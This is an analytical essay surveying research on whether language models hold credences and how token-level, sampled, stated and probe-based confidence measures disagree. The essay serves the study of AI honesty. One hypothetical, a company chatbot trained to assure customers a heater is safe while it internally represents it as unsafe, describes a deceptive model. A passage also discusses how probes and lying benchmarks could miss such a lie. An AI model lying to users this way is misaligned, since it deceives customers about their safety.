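The first claim matters because talk of a model's confidence could be taken less seriously in two ways. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could be shorthand for a fact about token probabilities, but the sentence is about who directed a film, not which word comes next. Or it could describe a useful number that engineers have extracted from the model, without implying that the model is confident of anything. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want to build honest models, and warn that a model could imitate a well-calibrated person. The warning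 makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own for the imitation to misrepresent. Anyone interested in honesty has to consider this difference, though a hospital that just wants reliable risk estimates can ignore it.

Researchers may be wrong to assume that models have credences. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and they think the best case for attributing credences to models would be that credences explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout. It may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may only have learned statistical patterns in language. Probes add some evidence, because they can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But Keeling and Street point out that a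 desire could also correlate with the truth, if the model happened to want true things to be true. And an internal state that only marks statements as true or false would not be a degree of confidence.

Stated confidence illustrates their third claim most clearly. Asked how sure it is about Fincher, a model might output 75% in one run and 90% in the next, because the computer samples each answer. The figure depends partly on chance, so no single report can be the credence. A hundred reports might be a better guide. If the most common is 95% and nearly all the others are within two points of it, one could infer that the model is about 95% sure, just as a person who is 95% sure might say 94% one day and 96% another. Keeling and Street allow that this might work, but nobody has described a mechanism that would make the reports cluster around the model's credence.

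### From "Yes" to a number

Token-level probabilities avoid the noise of sampling, since anyone with access to the model can read them directly. The simplest bridge principle says that a model's credence in a claim X is the probability it gives to the token "Yes" after a question s_X that invites it to affirm or deny X:

cr(X) = p("Yes" | s_X)

The trouble is that "Yes" is only one way of agreeing. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "Yes", 0.3 to "yes" and 0.2 to "Absolutely". The simple principle puts its credence at 0.4, although it would agree nine times out of ten. Keeling and Street therefore consider an additive principle, which sums over the set A of all affirmations:

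cr(X) = Σ_{t∈A} p(t | s_X)

The additive principle fails because some of the probability goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim. Keeling and Street give the examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke". Such tokens get little probability, but the opening words of a refusal can get a lot. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to affirmations, 0.05 to denials and 0.50 to the opening words of a refusal. The additive principle puts the model's credence at 0.45, as if it leaned against the claim, even though it is nine times as likely to affirm the claim as to deny it.

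The normalised principle corrects for this by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials, where D is the set of denials:

cr(X) = Σ_{t∈A} p(t | s_X) / (Σ_{t∈A} p(t | s_X) + Σ_{t∈D} p(t | s_X))

The credence is now 0.9, but this calculation leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". We count "Yes" and "No" because they express an attitude to the claim, and ignore "triangle" because it doesn't. "Probably" expresses an attitude too, so leaving it out is arbitrary. Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle for this reason.

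If a model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Yes", 0.18 to "No" and 0.12 to "probably", its credence depends on which principle we use to derive it and on whether "probably" counts as agreement.

| Principle | "Probably" left out | "Probably" counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Additive | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Normalised | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Neither treatment of "probably" is satisfactory. Counting it as full agreement ignores that it is weaker than "Yes". Leaving it out can make the result depend on answers the model almost never gives. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.98 to "probably", 0.019 to "Yes" and 0.001 to "No". Under the normalised principle, its credence is 0.95. If 0.009 moves from "Yes" to "No", its credence drops to 0.5, even though the model still says "probably" 98% of the time.

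We could instead give each word a confidence level and take the average, weighted by how likely each word is. With "Yes" at 1, "probably" at 0.75 and "No" at 0, the model in the table has a credence of 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.79. But this method gives the same credence, 0.75, to a model that always says "probably" and to one that says "Yes" in three quarters of its runs and "No" in the rest, even though only the first ever expresses uncertainty. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine how likely a word is with how much confidence it expresses.

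Longer answers are harder to handle because a sentence can express agreement in endless ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) first computes the probability of each complete phrase, then maps phrases to states of the world. The mapping still has to account for hedges. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask what "probably heads" should map to when the only possible outcomes are heads and tails.

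Even a perfect formula for calculating credence from a model's probabilities would have to be applied to some wording of the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. A principle for calculating credence must therefore justify the wording it uses, or the set of wordings it averages over. Keeling and Street know of no principle that does this.

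### Credence by definition

Hofweber and colleagues accept the formula that Keeling and Street reject. Their proposal, the *Minimal Assent Connection*, defines a model's credence in a claim p by its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of every way of assenting, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for every way of dissenting. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice. They prefer not to instruct the model to answer yes or no, because the instruction would change the text the model is continuing, and they want a method that applies to any model as it is.

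The disagreement is partly about what a bridge principle is for. Keeling and Street want a number that tracks a mental state the model has independently of the formula, so they object when a formula ignores relevant evidence. If the formula instead defines credence, there is no separate state for it to misrepresent, though the definition can still be a bad one. Hofweber and colleagues want their number to reflect the strength of a belief, and they say that a stronger belief is harder to give up when it meets new evidence or conflicts with other beliefs. Researchers can test whether beliefs with high numbers are harder to give up in this way.

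Dies and colleagues ran a related test with probabilities from probes. They paired claims that had nearly the same probability for a model but differed in stability, which is how well a claim held up when the model's other beliefs were supposed true. They then challenged the model on each claim three times in conversation. In 10 of 12 models on each of three topics, the model's support for its original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable claim. The differences were small, and most were too uncertain to rule out zero. Still, they suggest that two beliefs with the same probability can differ in how easily they shift, so one number may not capture everything we mean by strength of belief.

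Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedged answers out of the definition. They want to be able to check whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is very high, as it should. If "I am certain" counted towards the credence, the words would help set the number we use to judge them. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", in which only the first part is assent.

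The matching norm requires a model's credence to be separate from its words. If a model answers "probably" every time and "probably" counts as assent, its credence is 1 and every answer understates its confidence. If "probably" doesn't count as assent, the words and the credence can match or differ. But the credence then comes entirely from answers the model hardly ever gives, which is the problem in the 0.98 example.

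They also don't require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Rational credences should, and Hofweber and colleagues think this standard applies to models trained to be truthful. A model with a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation has a total squared error of 0.52 whichever is true, which is worse than the 0.50 it would have with a credence of 0.5 in each. But a person with incoherent credences still has credences, and Hofweber and colleagues say the same of models. By their definition, a model that leans towards "no" for both a claim and its negation is irrational but has a low credence in each.

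In the complaint example, a model said yes both to a claim and to its negation. Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, such contradictory answers do not show that a model has no credences, because the definition makes credences easy to have. Any model that gives some probability to "yes" or "no" has a credence in every claim that anyone can put to it as a question, including claims that did not appear in its training data.

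The definition fails for a model that can lie, as Hofweber and colleagues admit. They say it measures *revealed* belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers to questions. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to insist that the company's heater is safe, but the chatbot internally represents the heater as unsafe. When asked "Is it the case that the heater is safe?", the chatbot gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, which the definition counts as its credence that the heater is safe. If it then tells a customer that the heater is certainly safe, its words match that credence almost perfectly.

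So a credence read from a model's answers cannot show that those answers are insincere. It can reveal a narrower fault, inconsistency, as when a model tells a customer "I'm not sure" but gives "yes" 0.99 when someone asks it directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses such differences to measure lying, and treats a model as holding a belief when its answers to related questions are consistent. This can catch a model that tells the truth in one setting and not in another, but the heater chatbot would pass if it gave the same false answer to every related question.

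### Who chooses the temperature?

A user can change a token-level probability by changing the temperature. If "Yes" has a score (or *logit*) of 2, "No" has a score of 1 and there are no other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.62 at 2. Other temperatures give every other figure between 0.5 and 1. With only two tokens, "Yes" always stays more likely than "No", but when an answer can be worded in several ways, the temperature can change which answer is more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives 0.4 to "Yes", 0.3 to "No" and 0.3 to "Nope". The normalised principle then gives a credence of 0.40. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 favours the most likely token and raises the credence to 0.61, which moves it from below 0.5 to above it.

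The sampling method has a similar effect on sampled frequencies. *Top-p* sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach a limit p. The earlier model, which gives 0.70 to "Yes", 0.18 to "No" and 0.12 to "probably", says "Yes" in 70% of runs when p is 1. Lowering p to 0.8 removes "probably" and raises the share of "Yes" to about 80%. When p is 0.6, only "Yes" is left, so the model says it every time.

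Keeling and Street object that a credence should belong to the model, whereas these measures depend on a temperature and sampling method that a user sets. They also offer a possible reply, that one setting is not arbitrary. Developers train the network at a particular temperature, typically 1, so its probabilities at that temperature are its own estimates, and setting top-p to 1 keeps every token in the draw. Keeling and Street accept that these settings remove the distortion, but they see no positive reason to think that the undistorted frequencies reveal a credence.

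The reply works best for a model that has only been through pre-training. Its probabilities at a temperature of 1 are its estimates of how text continues, and sampling at a temperature of 2 would distort them. Wagner and Abend mention research showing that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Reading the probability at a temperature of 1 therefore doesn't make it a degree of confidence about bananas themselves.

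After post-training, it is doubtful that these are even the model's estimates. Wagner and Abend describe a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss will be right most often if it always predicts heads. A model trained to predict well should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, even if it has no doubt that the coin often lands tails. The same applies to ordinary questions. If a model considers one birth date for the economist Mark Bils likelier than any other, its best answer is always that date, so it could give the date in 100 runs out of 100 without being certain of it.

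In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pre-trained distribution, so it does not put everything on one answer. With the usual form of penalty, training aims at a distribution in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is its pre-trained probability, r(y) is the average reward it earns and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pre-trained model gave "heads" 0.6, and a correct prediction earns one point. "Heads" then earns 0.6 points on average and "tails" earns 0.4. With β at 1, the trained model should give "heads" a probability of about 0.65. With β at 0.1, it should give about 0.92. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 1, and the coin is the same. The developer's choice of penalty has moved the number much as a user's choice of temperature would.

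Once training is over, the weights are fixed, so the probability at a temperature of 1 is a determinate number. But that doesn't make it a measure of confidence, because it partly reflects how hard the developer pushed the model towards its best answer.

Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. A model that aims at accuracy then has no reason to answer anything but 60%, because the question is about the chance, not the next toss. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better models and more training can fix this.

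This is sensible advice for someone who wants a good estimate of the world, but it creates a problem for judging honesty. If a model's credence simply is the figure it states, then any figure it states is honest, and the matching norm rules nothing out. Checking whether stated confidence is honest therefore requires a separate standard.

### Before or after the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token after the question is likely to be something like "Let's" rather than "Yes" or "No". To apply a bridge principle, a researcher therefore has to decide when to read the probability, and that decision can matter more than which formula they use.

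Suppose we ask a model whether a certain contract is valid. If we force an immediate answer, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55. If we let it reason, it concludes that the contract is valid in 70 of 100 runs, after which it gives "Yes" 0.99. In the other 30 it concludes the opposite and gives "Yes" 0.01. We could also average over all the reasoning that the model might write:

cr(X) = Σ_r p(r | s_X) · p("Yes" | s_X, r)

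where r stands for a piece of reasoning. This gives about 0.70, which is roughly what sampled frequency would show. So the model's credence could be 0.55, 0.99, 0.01 or 0.70.

For honesty, the natural choice is the credence a speaker has when she speaks. Someone asked whether 391 is prime might start with a hunch that it is, then find that it equals 17 × 23. She would be dishonest if she still reported her hunch. The experiment that cut models' reasoning short also gives evidence against relying on a model's immediate answer, since it suggests that a figure from before the reasoning may depend a good deal on the prompt.

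The probability of 0.99 for "Yes" after the reasoning may show only that the model is consistent with what it has just written. By then the text contains a sentence such as "so the contract is valid", and a model trained to write coherent text will almost always follow it with "Yes". The probability could therefore be as high after a weak argument as after a proof.

The average of 0.70 is the best guide to how the model will answer the next person who asks. But the model in one run has no record of the other 99, so to report 70% it would have to account for the fact that its reasoning often leads to different answers. A careful person might allow for this variation in her own reasoning, and we might want models to do the same so that their confidence is well founded, but a speaker can be honest without well-founded confidence.

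In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) consider how a model's beliefs may change as it takes in information during a conversation. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability, such as beliefs that new information does not generally overturn, but they do not settle the rules for such changes. Standard theories of credence give little help with reasoning because they mostly concern new evidence, whereas a model working through a contract is working out what follows from text it already has.

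Keeling and Street note that letting a model reason before it states its confidence does not remove chance either, since it could still have given a different figure. Wagner and Abend are more hopeful, and suggest that a language model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model of the question and take the probability from that. The figure might be very good, but it would not exist until the language model had built the statistical one, so there would be no earlier credence for it to match.

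### Looking for confidence inside the model

A measure that could catch the heater chatbot would have to use something other than its answers. Economists often use money to measure people's credences. They may pay a person 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the credence she announces. She then expects to earn the most by announcing her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses in deciding what to write.

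They set four conditions for such a state to count as a belief, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about settled matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and stay the same when someone rephrases a claim.
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
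- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way that a believer relies on a belief, to produce its output.

None of these is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on claims whose truth is already settled. Among those claims, the true ones also tend to be easy to check online or widely believed in the West, so a probe might have found one of those properties instead of truth. Coherence does not distinguish truth from these properties, because the claims that most Westerners believe may also fit together well. Herrmann and Levinstein also report some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern marking truth can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

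The hardest requirement to test is whether a model uses its internal representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark changed the internal activity that seemed to represent truth, then checked whether a model could still say if "Paris is in France" was true. If such a change reliably makes answers worse, the model was probably relying on that activity. But a model that deceives people also needs true beliefs, and would use them differently from a model that informs people. Researchers therefore can't easily say what counts as using a belief properly without knowing the model's goal.

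A probe for confidence must also output the model's own degree of confidence. When a probe gives a claim 0.7, the model may be 70% confident, or the probe may just be unable to detect what the model thinks. Calibrating the probe does not show which is true. If 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true, the score is a good guide to the truth, but the model could still be certain of every one of them and wrong about 30%. Dies and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own figures, which they treat as estimates of how well a claim is supported inside the model, not as observations of a single underlying credence.

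Claims on which a model ought to be unsure would help test whether a probe measures confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest examples like "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", about which nobody could reasonably have a firm belief. A probe that measures confidence should give about 0.5 both to this claim and to the claim that the number is odd. It should also give intermediate scores to claims with mixed evidence, whether or not they are true.

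The number would also have to affect what the model does. Lowering the internal state so that the probe reads 0.6 instead of 0.9 should make the model hedge more or accept fewer bets, without changing which answer it favours. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the use condition by checking whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether one hidden number can predict many of a model's answers. Both rely on behaviour, so a probe that passed similar tests would add evidence about what produces that behaviour.

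The scale of a probe's readings is a separate problem. Dies and colleagues calculated their stability scores in two ways. Both tended to put claims in a similar order, but the scores themselves differed a lot, with one method pushing nearly everything towards 1. The type of probe also mattered, as one alternative largely reproduced their results and another did so much less well. The matching norm requires an actual figure for a model's confidence. If readings of confidence behave the same way as the stability scores, researchers might be able to tell that a model is more confident of one claim than another, but not whether it is 70% or 90% confident.

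Finally, a probe can expose a lie only if its reading holds steady when the model contradicts it. A researcher could test this by instructing a model to deny claims it normally affirms and checking whether the probe still scores those claims highly. If the scores fall along with the answers, the probe has probably found what the model is about to say, and it would miss the heater chatbot's lie just as the probability of "yes" does.

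## How far do stated, token-level and sampled probabilities disagree?

Researchers have compared stated, token-level and sampled probabilities since 2022 and have often found large differences, even when the same model answers the same questions, so the choice between them matters. Most of these studies test how well each measure predicts whether an answer is right, which is a matter of calibration and discrimination, not honesty. The results still bear on whether a model has a single degree of confidence, because two measures cannot both be the model's credence if one separates right answers from wrong ones and the other barely does.

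### Early comparisons

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models propose answers and then asked the models whether those answers were true. They took the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence and found that large models were fairly well calibrated by this measure.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) used *expected calibration error* to compare the model before and after post-training. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps. A model that always gives 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. On multiple-choice questions, the error of GPT-4's token-level probabilities rose from about 0.01 after pre-training to about 0.07 after post-training.

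Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a chatbot's stated confidence can be a better guide than its token-level probabilities, which post-training may spoil. However, Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, notes that the stated figures were still too high when researchers simply asked for them. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that most stated figures fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, reports that when Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four possible answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer, calibration improved on two sets of questions and got worse on a third.

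*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar et al., 2024) compared models' stated confidence with their token-level probabilities. GPT-4 showed the closest agreement of the models tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always ranked answers in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. So even GPT-4 must often have stated more confidence in one answer than in another to which it gave a higher probability.

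### Sampled answers before and after post-training

Token-level probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. They took the frequency of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on school and competition mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions. The models included the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and ranged from very small to fairly large.

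Models that had only been pre-trained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On questions where a model gave the same answer about 70% of the time, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for both small and large models, although the small ones made more mistakes.

Nobody trains a model to do this, so the result needs explaining. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7, but on questions like this one its favourite is right only 60% of the time. Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, so the average penalty here is

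−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should produce improvements like this whenever they are easy to learn. But this adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. They tested this by training small add-ons for several Qwen models to predict the models' answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict this way were also better calibrated.

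If this explanation is right, a model should be poorly calibrated when it reasons in writing, because it can't predict its final answer in advance. Pre-trained models that worked through mathematics problems step by step were indeed badly calibrated, but in an unexpected direction. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right even though many runs reached a different one, so its frequency understated its accuracy. Suppose that 55 of 100 runs reach the same answer, and answers with this much agreement are right 98% of the time. If the model says it is almost certain of that answer, it greatly overstates how often it gives the answer but accurately describes how likely the answer is to be right.

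Many post-trained models were overconfident, but the type of post-training mattered. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model. The pre-trained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A version that had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers was much less well calibrated. Imitation training penalises a model for misplaced probability in the same way as pre-training, but learning from comparisons does not.

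The case for treating sampled frequency as a credence is therefore strongest for pre-trained models, not for the chatbots whose honesty people worry about. Even in a pre-trained model, calibration describes averages over many questions, so it does not show that the model is 70% confident on any one of them.

### Naming one destination or estimating them all

The widest gap between sampled and stated figures comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, in which Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. In one version, they asked for a single destination 300 times. The model named Chicago O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2, and in 97% of runs at a temperature of 1, with the rest going to Midway, Chicago's other large airport.

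In the other version, the model wrote out a probability for each destination. At each temperature, about 20 of these replies named 34 or 35 different destinations in total, and a single reply named roughly 19. The five most likely destinations received only 58% of the probability at the lower temperature and 46% at the higher one. The sampled and stated distributions were more than 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

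This isn't necessarily a fault. If a coin is biased towards heads, the best prediction is heads every time. Similarly, a travel agent who thinks that 20% of travellers from Indianapolis fly to Chicago, and fewer to any other city, should name Chicago whenever someone asks for the most likely destination. Her repeated answers show which destination she thinks is most likely, but not by how much.

The model was right to answer O'Hare every time if the request was for its best single guess. But if it was meant to play a randomly chosen traveller, as when researchers use models in place of survey respondents, its answers should have varied from run to run.

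Huang and colleagues reasonably treat the stated distribution as the model's beliefs about all the possible outcomes. When they repeated the request, the top of the distribution settled quickly, but the lower end kept changing, so whether the model gave a minor destination any chance at all depended on the run. Different sizes of Llama also gave very different distributions, so at least some of them described real travellers badly. But the figures are estimates of how many people go where, so the study does not show whether a model has two different credences in one claim. Testing for that requires several measures of confidence in the same answer.

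### Several measures of the same answers

Cacioli did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% of them right but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. Its stated confidence scored 0.554 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer scored 0.701, and probes of its internal activity scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where Cacioli placed them. (Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but for that measure Cacioli counted how many of ten answers were *correct*, which requires the answer key, so it says little about what the model could have reported.)

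Rescaling the stated probabilities could not close a gap like this. Discrimination depends only on how a measure ranks the answers, and rescaling does not change the ranking. Nearly all the stated probabilities were the same, so they barely ranked the answers.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which included a larger version of Gemma, reports a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, depending on the model, and 0.03 to 0.11 for token-level probabilities. The comparison favored token-level probabilities, because the researchers had first adjusted them with a temperature chosen to fit the models' actual accuracy. Token-level probability also helped to predict when models declined to answer, and stated confidence improved the prediction further, even after the researchers had corrected its calibration too.

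Stated confidence is therefore more than a noisy copy of the token-level probability, because such a copy would add nothing once that probability was known. This does not mean that the model has two credences. Two imprecise thermometers in one room measure the same temperature, yet each can improve the estimate because each makes its own errors.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on competition mathematics. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for three small models. The last column shows results after they altered the models' internal activity to correct the stated figures.

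| Model | Token-level probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Differences in measurement may explain why token-level errors reached around 70 points when Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in pre-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often an answer came back across separate runs, while Miao and Ungar used the probability that a model gave to its predicted answer. Miao and Ungar's prompt for solving problems also asked for working first. If they read the probability after the working, it would be high whenever the answer followed from what the model had just written, even if the answer was wrong. Whether stated or token-level confidence is better calibrated therefore depends on the task, on any rescaling, and on when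 researchers measure it.

### Is there a better figure inside the model?

Miao and Ungar think that the models in the table contain good information about their own reliability but don't use it when they state a confidence. They gave the models mathematics problems, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the internal activity just before the answer began. They also had each model attempt each problem 50 times to find how often it succeeded. A probe of the recorded activity could predict this success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with success rates averaged over groups of problems.

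They also asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem, without having it solve the problem, and trained another probe to predict that rating. Each probe amounts to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. The *cosine similarity* of two directions measures how closely they align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity between the probes for success and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

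Miao and Ungar could also change the confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated by pushing its activity along the direction for stated confidence. While the model was rating mathematics problems, pushing one way raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. To produce the corrected figures in the table, they read the predicted success rate from one probe and pushed the model until it stated roughly that figure.

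Miao and Ungar conclude that models state poorly calibrated confidence because they fail to read out a signal, not because they lack knowledge. If so, the models have something close to a hidden credence that their words misreport. The evidence for the signal is good, but the evidence that it is a credence is weaker, because Miao and Ungar trained the probe on the models' actual success rates, calculated from an answer key. If a student's pulse rose on the exam questions she was about to get wrong, a doctor could predict her mistakes from it, but this would not show that she had doubts she was failing to express.

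A success rate also differs from confidence in an answer. If a model makes an honest mistake and gives the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50, a perfect probe would output 0. Miao and Ungar's correction would then make the model's statement less honest but more useful.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the near-zero similarity means only that the two probes have no more in common than expected by chance. Miao and Ungar got much the same result when they compared larger groups of directions. However, they took the activity from different tasks, with the model about to solve a problem in one case and about to rate it in the other.

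When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the directions for stated confidence and success went from weakly aligned (similarity of up to 0.26) to opposed (as low as −0.63). They call this reasoning contamination. But their combined prompt told the model to give its confidence before the solution, so no written reasoning preceded the rating, and at most the prospect of solving the problem interfered with it.

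Other work finds more of a basis for stated confidence inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines where in the text and in which layers a model's confidence appears. According to Miao and Ungar's summary, the model stores a confidence signal in the tokens next to its answer and retrieves it when someone asks, and this signal contains more than the token-level probabilities do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the last point. In one layer of the larger Gemma, internal activity just before the answer began explained much of the stated confidence that token-level probability left unexplained, and token-level probability added almost nothing to what the activity explained.

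These results conflict less than they seem to. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate how sure they were that they could solve problems they had been told not to solve. A signal stored beside an answer can inform a rating only after the model has answered, and these models had not. "How sure are you that you can solve this?" and "How sure are you that this is right?" are different questions, and a person could also sensibly give different figures for them.

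### Different requests, different stated figures

Most of these comparisons use small models with public weights. Outsiders often can't repeat the work on the strongest commercial models. Huang and colleagues point out that most companies reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, if any. The companies also add hidden instructions and choose sampling settings that researchers can't fully see. Studies of current models therefore mostly compare different ways of asking for a stated probability.

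Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* tested 15 set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model judged how likely a claim was, then judged it again in a separate conversation with one new piece of information. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly with a water-splashing festival nearby. The stated probabilities moved in the right direction in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 points on average.

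When Jhang introduced the same information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. This is no sign of unstable confidence, since hearsay is weaker evidence and a careful person would also move less. (The new wording also made the models move in the *wrong* direction more often, which is harder to excuse.)

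Jhang also asked the models for five estimates, each with a weight, instead of one probability, while keeping the evidence and the claim the same. This reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. If a model had one definite credence, it therefore reported that credence poorly under at least one of the two requests.

A set of five estimates also has to be turned into a single figure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-6.1 Sol. Given a description of Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a list of birds, the model estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one figure. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and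 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, the plain average is 2.3%, and the two estimates with the highest weight are 1% and 2%. These differences don't matter in this example. In the experiments with new information, though, the choice between the highest-weighted estimate, the weighted average and the plain average changed how far the probability seemed to move, and the three methods came out in the same order in 14 of 15 set-ups.

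Jhang tested whether the five estimates, which avoid the extremes, are closer to what the model really thinks. Some of the problems had a correct probability. In one kind, 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of everyone else, so someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the condition. Only 11 of 45 planned tests of the five-estimate format confirmed the effect Jhang had predicted. In later experiments, asking for weights made three kinds of error worse by about 2 to 4 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from the request for weights, which led the model to write different estimates.

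Stated probabilities are not random, all the same. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models for probabilities over the possible answers to 4,975 problems, before and after showing them evidence such as a score from an automatic checker. The changes roughly followed

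log q′(i) = α (log q(i) + log b(i)) + c

where q(i) and q′(i) are the probabilities of answer i before and after, b(i) is the support that the evidence gives it, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 1 and b(i) is how probable the evidence would be if answer i were right, this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a credence.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.6, and the evidence favours that answer by two to one. The probability rises to 0.75 if α is 1, to 0.63 if α is 0.5, and to 0.84 if α is 1.5. Farmer and colleagues found that the pattern of change was regular, but that α varied with the prompt, the form of the evidence and the method of extracting probabilities. They do not treat it as a fixed property of a model.

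Stated probabilities can also be too low. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models recent news and current betting-market prices, then asked them to forecast real events, such as who would win a championship. For outcomes that did happen, most models gave lower probabilities than the market prices implied, especially where those prices implied near-certainty. GPT-5 stayed fairly close to the market, while Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Models of a kind that claim near-certainty on trivia can therefore be cautious when asked for a forecast, so no fixed correction for overconfidence will turn a stated probability into a credence.

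### Why the measures disagree

Some causes of these disagreements suggest that a model has a credence that it misstates or that the measure gets wrong, while others suggest that it has no single credence to report.

Uncertainty about wording is the least troubling source of disagreement. If a model's answers vary only between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", grouping them by meaning removes the disagreement. This suggests that the model has a single credence that was measured badly.

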